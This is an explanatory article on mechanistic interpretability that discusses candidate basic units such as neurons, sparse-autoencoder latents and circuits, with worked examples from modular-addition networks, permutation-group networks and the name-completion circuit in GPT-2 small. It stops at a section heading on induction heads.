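# What Counts as a Basic Unit in Mechanistic Interpretability: Features, Circuits and Internal Search

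## What it means to call part of a transformer basic

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by examining the computation inside it. A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations, and an automatic training process sets the numbers, called weights, that govern them. Developers design the training process, but they do not write the steps by which the finished network turns an input into an output, and they usually do not know what those steps are. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes recovering the steps as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it.

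Breaking the network into parts is hard. An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability papers, compares the problem to reverse engineering ordinary software. A programmer thinks of a program's memory as separate, named variables, but someone who has only the finished program must first work out where each variable begins and ends.

A *basic unit*, or primitive, is a part that researchers treat as needing no further division in an explanation. They have proposed neurons, attention heads, directions, many-dimensional shapes, pieces of the weights and whole circuits as basic units. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, warn against choosing a unit by habit, because researchers tend to assume that a network is organised at whatever level their method gave promising results. They recommend treating the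 choice of unit as a hypothesis in its own right.

### The parts in the blueprint

Most of this research concerns transformers, the design behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, often thousands long. The list then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step from one layer to the next like this, leaving out a rescaling operation:

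$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream entering layer $\ell$. Because each layer only adds to the stream, the stream at any depth is the sum of one contribution from the input and one from each component so far, and a researcher can study these terms separately. An *activation* is the list of numbers that a network computes at a given layer and position for a given input.

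The attention step, $\mathrm{Attn}$, consists of several attention heads that work in parallel to move information between positions in the text. At each position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors from that position and all earlier ones. It then copies a weighted mixture of a third set of vectors, the values, from those positions to the current one. The weights are $\mathrm{softmax}(q \cdot k / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})$, where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the number of entries in each vector. A close match between query and key gives a large weight.

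The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

$W_1$ and $W_2$ are weight matrices, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constants, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $\sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$ is one neuron. The neuron's row of $W_1$ determines which inputs activate it, and its column of $W_2$ determines what it then adds to the stream. Activations change with every input while the weights stay fixed, so a researcher can look for basic units in either.

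Parts can also form a *circuit*, a connected set that together produces a given behaviour. A small circuit appears in transformers with two layers of attention and no MLPs. Given the tokens A B C A B, such a model predicts C. A head in the first layer adds information about each token to the next position, so the position holding C also carries the information "B came before". A second head, at the final B, uses that information to attend to C and copies it. The second head cannot do this without the first, so the basic unit for "continue a repeated sequence" could be either the second head alone or the pair.

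### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

Neurons were the obvious place to start, and early work on image networks studied them one by one, much as neuroscience had long treated the nerve cell as its unit. Some neurons have a clear function, but many are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in a small language model is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Another, in a classic vision model, responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Sharkey and colleagues note that attention heads have the same problem.

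There is even less reason to study single coordinates in the residual stream. Inside an MLP, the function $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron's axis special to the computation. No such function acts on the stream, so one could rotate all its coordinates, adjust the weights that read from and write to it, and get the same outputs.

So researchers turned to *directions*. A direction is a fixed vector in the space of activations, and how far an activation points along it gives a number. That number might track a variable such as whether the text is in French. If the network itself represents and uses that variable, the variable is a *feature*. The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons is *superposition*, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions.

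Three features in a two-dimensional space show how this can work. Point their directions 120 degrees apart:

$$a_1 = (1, 0), \quad a_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad a_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, measuring the activation along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. Setting the negative readings to zero recovers the right answer. If all three features are active at equal strength, the vectors add up to zero and the information is lost. The scheme therefore works only when few features are active at once. Someone who studied the first coordinate alone, as if it were a neuron, would see it change with all three features and find no common theme. Spaces with thousands of dimensions can hold far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number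 of dimensions.

Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it. They cite Lecomte and colleagues, who showed in 2024 that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them to give every feature its own neuron.

### Learned dictionaries

If features are overlapping directions, researchers need a way to find the directions without knowing in advance what to look for. The usual tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, a small separate network that researchers train on the activations of the one they want to explain. It approximates each activation $h$ as a constant plus a weighted sum of directions:

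$$h \approx \hat h = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, d_i$$

The directions $d_1, \dots, d_m$ are the dictionary, the same for every input. The strengths $z_i$ change with the input, and the SAE computes them in one step, $z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}} h + b_{\text{in}})$, with a $\sigma$ that rules out negative values. The dictionary is larger than the activation, commonly two to sixteen times its length. Training minimises

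$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

averaged over a large collection of text. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that makes it costly to use many directions at once, and $\lambda$ sets how costly. The natural penalty would be a simple count of the non-zero strengths, but a count jumps from one whole number to the next and gives training no slope to follow, so the sum of the strengths stands in for it. One side effect is that the strengths come out too small. Newer designs avoid this, for example by keeping the $k$ largest strengths and setting the rest to zero.

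Each element of the dictionary is a *latent*. People often call latents "features", which assumes the answer to the question: a latent belongs to the SAE, and whether it matches a variable that the original network uses is something to find out. (Larger dictionaries often replace one latent with several narrower ones, which is one reason for doubt.)

An SAE describes what an activation contains at one point, but not the step that produced it. A *transcoder* has nearly the same form, but it is trained to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input, again through a few active latents. It can stand in for the MLP's computation, with latents that people can hope to interpret. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent in one layer can also contribute to the imitated outputs of all later layers.

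### Changing a part to see what happens

A latent that is active on every mention of Paris might still have no effect on the model's output, so researchers check by intervening. *Ablation* means switching a part off, or replacing its activation with something uninformative such as its average, to see whether the output changes. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, sets a latent's activation to zero at one token position and recomputes everything after it. This measures the latent's whole effect, including the part that a faster linear estimate misses.

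*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of the network into another. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher runs it on "The Colosseum is in", saves the activation of some part $S$, and inserts the saved value into the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Rome", then $S$ carries information about the landmark on which the answer depends. With $M$ as a score for the correct answer, $x$ as the input and $\tilde h_S$ as the inserted value, the effect is

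$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big)$$

Both methods give causal evidence, but people sometimes read too much into the results. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that a successful ablation establishes an effect only for that kind of ablation on the prompts tested. It does not show that the behaviour is located only in that part, that the result will hold on new prompts, or what the part computes. Also, when researchers ablate attention heads, later components partly compensate for the loss, by an amount that varies with the input. Hu and colleagues compare this with work on zebra finches, in which suddenly silencing one brain region stopped the song at once, while permanent damage to the same region caused only a temporary deficit. The sudden effect came partly from disruption to downstream regions.

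### What a basic unit might have to pass

There is no agreed standard for calling a part basic. The demands that researchers make come down to roughly these:

- Nobody can usefully divide the part any further.
- The list of parts is complete, so that together they account for the activation or behaviour.
- Independent methods, or repeated runs of one method, find the same list.
- Researchers can change the part without changing the others.
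- The network uses the part.
- Naming the part makes the description of the network shorter.

The demand for use has the most developed tests. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) adopts a strict version as its working hypothesis: a network represents addition in some part if that part is active whenever the network adds, and removing it leaves the network unable to do common sums it could do before. Barez and colleagues ask for necessity (the behaviour disappears without the part), sufficiency (the part produces the behaviour alone) and specificity (changing the part leaves other behaviours as they were). Specificity overlaps with the demand for separate change. Being able to read a variable off the activations meets none of these criteria, since networks can carry information that their later layers never use.

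Dictionaries have done poorly on agreement between methods. Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs of the same design, trained on the same data from different random starting points, often share fewer than half their latents, although the common and clear ones tend to recur. Even when one dictionary reconstructs well, a different one may do equally well.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives precise conditions under which there is only one right list of directions. It compares dictionaries of directions by their size and by their description length, the largest number of entries needed for any one input. Suppose some dictionary of $M$ directions describes every activation exactly, using at most $K$ at a time. Suppose also that the directions overlap in a sufficiently well-behaved way, and that the inputs combine them freely, at varied strengths.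 Then no other well-behaved dictionary can describe every activation exactly with a shorter description length, and any smaller one must sometimes use at least $2K$ entries. Any that matches the original in both size and description length must contain the same entries, though perhaps in a different order.

In the paper's illustration, a person sees a tree beside a sidewalk from the window every day. The single word "sidewalktree" would save effort in describing that view, but to describe a tree on its own, the person would also have to invent "nosidewalk". The vocabulary would still have two words, just as it would with "tree" and "sidewalk", but describing a lone tree would take both of them.

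The theorem applies only if such a dictionary exists, which is far from certain. In tests on two models that turn text into vectors, Peng and colleagues find more agreement between SAEs of different sizes than the usual account suggests. But the illustration also shows how the demands can conflict. If the person never sees a tree alone, "sidewalktree" gives the shorter description, and no observation from that window can separate the sidewalk from the tree. Similarly, Joshi and colleagues note that if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, a method that learns from those changes cannot recover them as two variables, even if the network has two.

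Completeness also conflicts with brevity. A full list of the network's neurons and weights is complete, everyone who compiles it gets the same result, and anyone can change one entry without changing the rest. But the list is useless as an explanation because it is no shorter than the network it describes. Circuits tend to be short but incomplete. Researchers want a circuit with few parts that is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, but Barez and colleagues report that circuits rarely meet all three criteria and that a typical one explains 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the behaviour. Adding parts would explain the rest, but the circuit would no longer be small.

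### Two properties, four objects or twenty images

A hypothetical vision model names four kinds of object: blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs and red cubes. Researchers study one of its layers on twenty images. That layer represents the object's colour and shape, which the next layer uses to pick the word. The studied layer also represents minor cues. A furry surface makes "blue egg" slightly more likely, and a slightly translucent one favours "blue cube".

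The natural description of the layer has two features, colour and shape, and it matches how the next layer works. Another description has four features, with a direction for each type of object. A list of all twenty images with the network's response to each is also an accurate account of everything the researchers observed.

An SAE will not reliably learn the two properties. Let red be a step of length 1 along a direction $r$ and blue a step the opposite way, and let cube and egg be the same for a perpendicular direction $c$. Because strengths cannot be negative, a dictionary of properties needs four latents (red, blue, cube and egg), and a dictionary of object types also needs four. If we ignore the minor cues, both dictionaries reconstruct every image perfectly. For a red cube, the property dictionary uses two latents at strength 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. The type dictionary uses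 one latent, pointing along $r + c$, at strength $\sqrt2$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. The penalty therefore favours the type dictionary, although the network in this example computes with colour and shape.

The result depends on the images, which have none of the variety that Peng and colleagues' theorem requires, since every colour and every shape appears at full strength. If we add a dull red cube, with colour at 0.3 and shape at 1, the property dictionary's penalty for it is $1.3\lambda$, while the type dictionary has to mix "red cube" with "blue cube" and its penalty is still $1.41\lambda$. With enough dull colours, the property dictionary has the lower penalty overall. Widening the dictionary has the opposite effect. With twenty latents, the SAE can give each image its own direction, minor cues included, and reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active latent.

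By this standard, a division is *too coarse* when one of its parts covers things the network handles separately, and *too fine* when it splits something the network handles as one. The list of twenty images is too fine, because the next layer does much the same thing with every red cube, and the list can't be used to predict what happens with a twenty-first image. A single part called "object" would be too coarse. The four object types are both too coarse and too fine. "Red cube" combines two variables that the next layer uses separately, while redness is split between red cubes and red eggs, so a researcher would have to turn one latent down and another up to change a cube from red to blue. These judgments depend on what the network does next. If the next layer had four neurons, one tuned to each type, the four types would be a good choice.

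Much of the argument about features comes from people using the word in different ways. Researchers tend to define features as the primitives of the algorithm that the network implements. This standard is demanding because there may be no single clean algorithm to find, and the confirmed examples come from small networks trained on tasks such as arithmetic. In practice, people usually use the word more loosely, to mean a noticeable property of the input that the network represents and that researchers can manipulate to change the output in a sensible way. The language of a text is a typical example. Theoretical papers often treat features as given. The researcher feeds a list of them into a toy model and studies how the model stores them, without having to decide what counts as a feature.

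Recent definitions of a feature still differ. Barez and colleagues tie a feature to a concept and require that it affect behaviour. Joshi and colleagues define it as a subspace and treat whether it means anything as a separate question. Even true primitives might not mean anything to people. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* points out that a network could compute entirely with directions in superposition even if many of them matched no human-interpretable concept.

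Candidate features can be placed on a spectrum. At one end is pure memorisation, with a feature for each input, like the list of twenty images. Next comes case analysis, which sorts inputs into groups that the network treats alike, such as the four object types. At the far end are the variables of the algorithm itself. These are probably best for predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, since an explanation built from the wrong variables will tend to fail somewhere new. Case analysis is also useful, and software testers use it all the time. If a network behaves uniformly within each of four groups, researchers can check four cases instead of every possible image. Sometimes memorisation is the correct explanation. A language model that has learned the birth dates of celebrities has very likely just stored them, and for those facts one unit per celebrity may be as basic as the explanation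 can get.

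## Modular addition: several lists of parts for one small network

Modular addition means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. With a modulus of 12 it is clock arithmetic, where 10 + 3 = 1. If neural networks have true basic units, researchers should be able to find them in networks trained on this task, because they can run every possible input, they already know the mathematics, and the networks are small enough to examine weight by weight.

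Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons to add modulo 113. The training data covered 30 percent of the 12,769 possible input pairs. The network soon memorised those pairs but still failed on the others. After around 10,000 rounds of training, it became almost perfect on pairs it had never seen, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. Memorisation can't explain this, so the finished network must have some general method of adding.

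### Adding by rotation

The method treats each number as an angle. For a frequency $k$ and modulus $P$, let $w = 2\pi k/P$. The network's first step, the embedding, stores $a$ as $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, and does the same for $b$. The attention and MLP layers then produce the cosine and sine of the combined angle, using the standard identities:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
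$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Finally, the network gives every candidate answer $c$ an output score, or logit, of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. The score is highest, at 1, when $c$ is the right answer. The network does all this at five frequencies ($k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the scores.

Take 3 + 6 with a modulus of 7, where the answer is 2. At $k=1$ each number is a step of about 51.4 degrees, so 3 has cosine and sine (−0.90, 0.43) and 6 has (0.62, −0.78). The identities give a cosine of (−0.90)(0.62) − (0.43)(−0.78) ≈ −0.22 and a sine of (0.43)(0.62) + (−0.90)(−0.78) ≈ 0.97. That is the point at 102.9 degrees, which is where 2 sits. The scores are then:

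| Candidate answer | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

One frequency is enough to get the right answer, but adding the second widens its lead over the runners-up from 0.38 to 1.60. With a modulus of 113, any single frequency gives a lead of only about 0.0015, so using several helps a great deal.

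The evidence for this account is strong. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits significantly increased the loss, the measure of error that training minimises, while removing everything except the five cut it by 70 percent. Nanda and colleagues also ran similar tests on earlier snapshots of the network. They found that the rotation method had been growing gradually long before the sudden jump in accuracy, and that the jump came while training was removing the memorised answers.

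These tests favour the frequency as the basic unit. A frequency needs two directions, one for the cosine and one for the sine, and a group of neurons, so it is not the same as a single neuron or a single direction. Frequency 14 has 44 neurons.

### Clock and pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this method the clock algorithm and described an alternative. For addition modulo 59, it compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was fixed to give both numbers equal weight. The clock algorithm has to multiply a quantity computed from $a$ by one computed from $b$. Ordinary attention can do that because its weights depend on the input and multiply the values it copies. With fixed attention, the MLP receives only the sum of the two embeddings.

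The pizza algorithm works from that sum, or equivalently from the midpoint between the two points on the circle. In the example above, the midpoint of 3 and 6 lies at 231.4 degrees. Doubling that and subtracting a full turn gives 102.9 degrees, the position of 2 again. But the midpoint is inside the circle, at only 0.22 of the radius from the centre, and this weakens the score:

$$\text{clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{pizza: } |\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\,\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

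So the two algorithms make different predictions. Both 1 + 1 and 3 + 6 equal 2 modulo 7. At a single frequency, the clock algorithm gives 2 the same score for both sums, but the pizza algorithm's score for 3 + 6 is only 0.22 times its score for 1 + 1. If two numbers are directly opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is the centre, which gives the pizza algorithm no information about their sum.

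Zhong and colleagues turned this into a measure called distance irrelevance. It is close to 0 when the correct answer's score depends only on the difference between the inputs, and close to 1 when the difference does not matter. Its value was 0.17 for the fixed-attention network and 0.85 for the standard one. When they kept just one circle of the fixed-attention network's embedding, the pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in the logits, compared with 75 percent for the clock formula. They could shift networks from one algorithm to the other by blending fixed and ordinary attention in different proportions, and the transition was fairly sharp.

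These are two lists of steps for one task, and there are probably more. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy had properly circular embeddings. Some others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

### Three accounts of the MLP

Neither algorithm explains how a layer of neurons produces the required sines and cosines. Each neuron only adds up its inputs and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

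Nanda and colleagues described the MLP as helping to *multiply* the sines and cosines. They checked this by comparing its activations with the predicted products on every pair of inputs. When they replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas containing such products, the loss rose by only 3 percent. Their account predicts the layer's output very well but does not explain how the weights produce it. Verifying the account requires going through all the inputs, which puts it near the memorisation end of the spectrum.

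One member of the team later guessed, after studying other toy networks, that the MLP computes a *difference of two squares*:

$$xy = \tfrac14(x+y)^2 - \tfrac14(x-y)^2$$

A ReLU neuron's response is a straight line with one bend, and several together can approximate a parabola. If this account is right, some neurons should respond to $x+y$ and others to $x-y$, with their bends at different places.

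Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found something else in networks with fixed attention. There the MLP approximates an *integral*:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2} + \phi\right)\right]\cos(wc + 2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac23 \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

A standard way to estimate an integral is to add up the areas of thin rectangles under the curve. Here each neuron supplies one rectangle. The neuron's phase $\phi$, the shift of its wave, sets the rectangle's position, and the neuron's weights set the rectangle's width.

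This account predicts that each neuron's input and output weights have the same frequency, that the output phase is double the input phase, and that the phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle. All three predictions held in the main network that Yip and colleagues studied, and the neurons' sum was within 3 to 5 percent of the true integral. The squares account does not predict an even spread. It also fails in these networks because the MLP receives only the sum of the embeddings, so no neuron can respond to $x-y$.

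The integral does not fit every network equally well. Of 151 networks that Yip and colleagues trained, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every relevant neuron, and in 54 of those the phases were roughly evenly spaced. All 151 had fixed attention, so the result does not directly show what the MLP in the original network does.

The clock formula fitted the main network's logits better than the pizza formula did ($R^2$ of 0.98 against 0.86), even though the network could not have been running the clock algorithm as described. Yip and colleagues traced this to a second, much weaker wave in each neuron, at double the main frequency. It adds to the correct answer's score where the pizza algorithm is weakest, for numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle, which makes the outputs look like those of a clock. A researcher who relied on the fit to the outputs would therefore have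 named the wrong parts. Dismissing the weak waves as noise would also have been a mistake, because the network uses them to handle its hardest cases.

### Shuffling five objects: representations or cosets

Modular addition is an example of a *group*, a set with a rule for combining any two elements into another, in which every combination can be undone. Another is the set of 120 ways to shuffle five objects, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other and, unlike in addition, the order matters.

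Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks on several groups, including this one, and proposed that the rotation method was a special case of a more general method that uses *representations*. A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying the matrices for two elements gives the matrix for their combination. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, with a different representation for each frequency. Mathematicians already have a list of the representations that do not break down into smaller ones, which looks like what someone searching for primitives would want.

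On this account, the network looks up the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them, and scores each candidate $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c^{-1})$, which is largest when $c$ is the right answer. In the main five-object network, two representations explained 84.8 percent of the variation in the logits, and removing the rest did no harm. Networks from other training runs used the same general method with different representations.

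Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and reached a different conclusion. They found no matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where the matrix is a single number. Instead they found neurons that sort shuffles into *cosets*, such as the set of all shuffles that put object 5 in position 1. A neuron for this coset adds one number that depends on the first input to another that depends on the second, and the two cancel exactly when the combined shuffle belongs to the coset. So if the neuron is active, object 5 is not in position 1. There are 25 combinations of object and position, which together identify any shuffle.

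If the network relies on whether the two numbers cancel, it should work better with ReLU replaced by the absolute value, because it would then detect negative sums as well as positive ones. Stander and colleagues made this change and the loss fell, which the representation account gives no reason to expect. They also argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted cosets just as well. A neuron that is constant on cosets will tend to look as if it uses only a few representations.

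*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but that neither had explained how the neurons work together. Its account starts from a small set of vectors that the representation's matrices permute. For shuffles of four objects, one such set is the corners of a tetrahedron. For five objects, the most common case is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. A complete circuit has at least one neuron for every ordered pair of vectors, so the five-vector case needs at least 25 neurons. A neuron built this way uses a single representation and is constant on cosets, and Wu and colleagues proved that any neuron input with both properties must have this form.

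The larger unit also explains why networks learn one representation of the group of permutations of five objects far more often than another with matrices of the same size, which was an old puzzle. The smallest set of vectors for the more common representation has five members and needs 25 neurons, while the smallest set for the other has ten and needs 100.

### Scoring explanations by proof

Wu and colleagues also preferred their account because they could prove more with it. Their proof method comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which applied it to tiny transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. As *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes it, researchers convert an explanation into a program that reads the network's weights and returns a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. The guarantee has to hold even if the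 explanation is wrong. Running the network on every input gives a perfect guarantee but takes the longest and requires no understanding. A program that always returns zero is fast and correct, but its guarantee is useless. A good explanation should give a high guarantee in less time than running every input, so the score rewards both accuracy and brevity.

Wu and colleagues' program first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates the margin by which the right answer's score exceeds the others. It then calculates the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the margin is larger than that maximum difference, the real network must give the right answer.

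They tried this on 100 networks trained on the five-object group. Brute force took 2.20 seconds on average, and the program based on sets of vectors took 0.75 seconds. That program's guarantee was close to 100 percent for about half the networks and zero for the rest. The coset program's guarantee was zero for every network.

The zeros need careful interpretation, because turning an informal explanation into a program involves choices. Wu and colleagues admit that theirs may have been too pessimistic about cosets. A zero for their own account was more informative. When they inspected the networks that had scored zero, they found that many were built differently, for example with some of the pairs of vectors missing. Interventions were much less discriminating. When Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe, the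 results still seemed to support that account.

Proofs also have trouble with small errors. Yip and colleagues' program, which does not need to run every input, could guarantee only that the MLP was within 48 to 70 percent of the ideal integral, though the actual error was 3 to 5 percent. A proof must assume that unexplained deviations add up in the worst possible way, and *Compact Proofs* names this as a key obstacle. The problem would presumably be much worse in a large language model.

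### Whether clock and pizza are different at all

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct challenge to the two-algorithm picture. The researchers grouped all the neurons that share a frequency and looked at the shape that each group's inputs trace out over all pairs of numbers. The shape was a flat disc in Zhong and colleagues' own pizza network, as expected, but it was practically the same disc in their clock network. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave the same result. The researchers conclude that the clock circuit is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

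Adding the two embeddings without multiplying them produces the disc. If the disc appears at the MLP's input, attention is not doing the multiplication that the clock algorithm requires. A design that kept the two embeddings separate produced a torus (a doughnut shape) instead, but the disc is a flattened version of that torus.

Evidence from outputs can still seem to support the clock. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990 for all its networks, which clearly indicates the clock. It also warns against judging by fit alone, since each formula explains 81 percent of the variation in artificial data generated from the other. These results do not necessarily conflict with the discs, because Yip and colleagues had already shown that pizza-style computation can produce clock-like scores.

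Later studies support the frequency as a unit more consistently than they support any account of how the network combines frequencies. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same products of sines and cosines in a network that draws the answer as an image. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied a simpler network without attention and again found one frequency per neuron, with doubled phases. They proved that frequencies compete inside each neuron during training and that the random starting weights determine which one dominates. Single neurons give noisy answers, and the noise cancels only across a group with balanced phases. The neuron is therefore too small a unit to explain why the answer is right, though it is the natural unit for explaining which frequencies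 the network learns.

The network's method can also be described more coarsely. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) compares it to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number's remainders modulo 3 and modulo 4 determine its remainder modulo 12. Each frequency narrows the answer to an approximate coset, and a few of these cosets together leave only one number. At this level of description, clock and pizza are two implementations of the same algorithm.

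Even the number of frequencies can depend on how the researcher labels the inputs. Earlier work on modular *multiplication* had reported that networks use all the frequencies rather than a short list. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) showed that this result came from listing the numbers in their usual order. Modulo 7, every nonzero number is a power of 3. For instance, 2 is 3², 6 is 3³ and 5 is 3⁵. Multiplying 2 by 6 means adding the exponents 2 and 3, which gives 3⁵, or 5. With the numbers relabelled by their exponents, multiplication becomes addition and the short list of frequencies comes back.

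## Completing a name: heads, neurons or whole circuits as parts

Researchers can't run every possible input through a language model, so they usually pick one narrow task and look for the parts that handle it. One well-known task is to finish the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer should be "Mary", since John is the one giving. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, gets this right. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the correct name above the other 99.3 percent of the time, with an average lead of 3.56 logits.

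A model can do the task by listing the names so far, crossing out any that appear twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads that works roughly this way. If a whole circuit can be a basic unit, this one is a good candidate, because people can describe its job in one sentence.

### Seven kinds of head

The researchers started at the output and worked backwards with *path patching*, a form of activation patching in which the change reaches only chosen components, by direct routes that skip other heads. They took the inserted activations from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, which have no single right answer. If patching a route greatly reduced the correct name's lead, they added the head at the start of that route to the circuit, then looked for heads that fed into it.

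| Kind of head | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | The word after the first "John" | Copies information about "John" onto that word |
| Duplicate-token | The second "John" | Attends to the first "John" and records its position |
| Induction | The second "John" | Attends to the word after the first "John" and also signals the position |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | The last word | Reads that signal and turns the name movers away from "John" |
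| Name mover | The last word | Attends to "Mary" and copies it to the output |
| Negative name mover | The last word | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | The last word | Takes over the copying if the name movers are off |

Good evidence supports some of these descriptions. To check that the three name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five outputs more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

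The S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name, "John", and the position where it first appears, but the position matters more. Replacing the position information from the duplicate-token and induction heads did at least 88 percent as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name while keeping its position the same did less than 8 percent as much.

Switching off all three name movers unexpectedly reduced the correct name's lead by only 5 percent, because backup heads took over the copying. Four of the eight main backup heads had already behaved much like name movers, while the others had been doing different things, such as copying both names equally. A head's role in this task therefore depends on which other heads are working, so it is awkward to treat the head as a part with a fixed function.

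### How well the circuit accounts for the task

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. Let $M$ be the whole model and $C$ the circuit, and let $F$ be the correct name's average lead after researchers replace everything outside a given set with its average activation on the three-name sentences. The tests use these differences:

$$\text{faithfulness: } |F(M) - F(C)|$$
$$\text{completeness: } |F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ for every } K \subseteq C$$
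$$\text{minimality: } |F(C \setminus K) - F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))| \text{ for some } K, \text{ for each head } v$$

The first two should be small and the third large. Completeness is meant to detect redundancy. Suppose a model has two identical circuits and needs only one of them. Either circuit alone is perfectly faithful. But if researchers remove all of the chosen circuit's parts from both the model and the circuit, the model still works because it has the other copy, while the circuit has nothing left.

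The 26 heads kept 87 percent of the model's lead, falling 0.46 logits short. Every head passed the minimality test, though some contributed as little as 1 percent of the original lead. The circuit did worse on the completeness test, which compares how it and the model respond when the same heads are removed from both. The responses were similar when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes, but when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found one that made the two differ by 3.09 logits, or 87 percent of the original lead. A simpler circuit, with no backup or negative heads, was about as faithful as the full one, so the researchers could not have decided which heads to include by faithfulness alone.

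The name-completion circuit consists of 26 heads, but it also relies on many parts outside it that nobody has explained. All the MLPs stayed on during these experiments. Switching off any single MLP after the first did little harm, but switching off all of them after the first left the model unable to do the task.

Still, the account predicted a new failure. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name appears twice, mentioning Mary twice should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. An extra mention of John instead lowered the error rate to 0.4 percent. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. But the result suggests that the circuit is a useful unit for explaining these sentences,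 even though its boundaries are unclear and it can be divided into smaller parts.

### Is an induction head one part or two?

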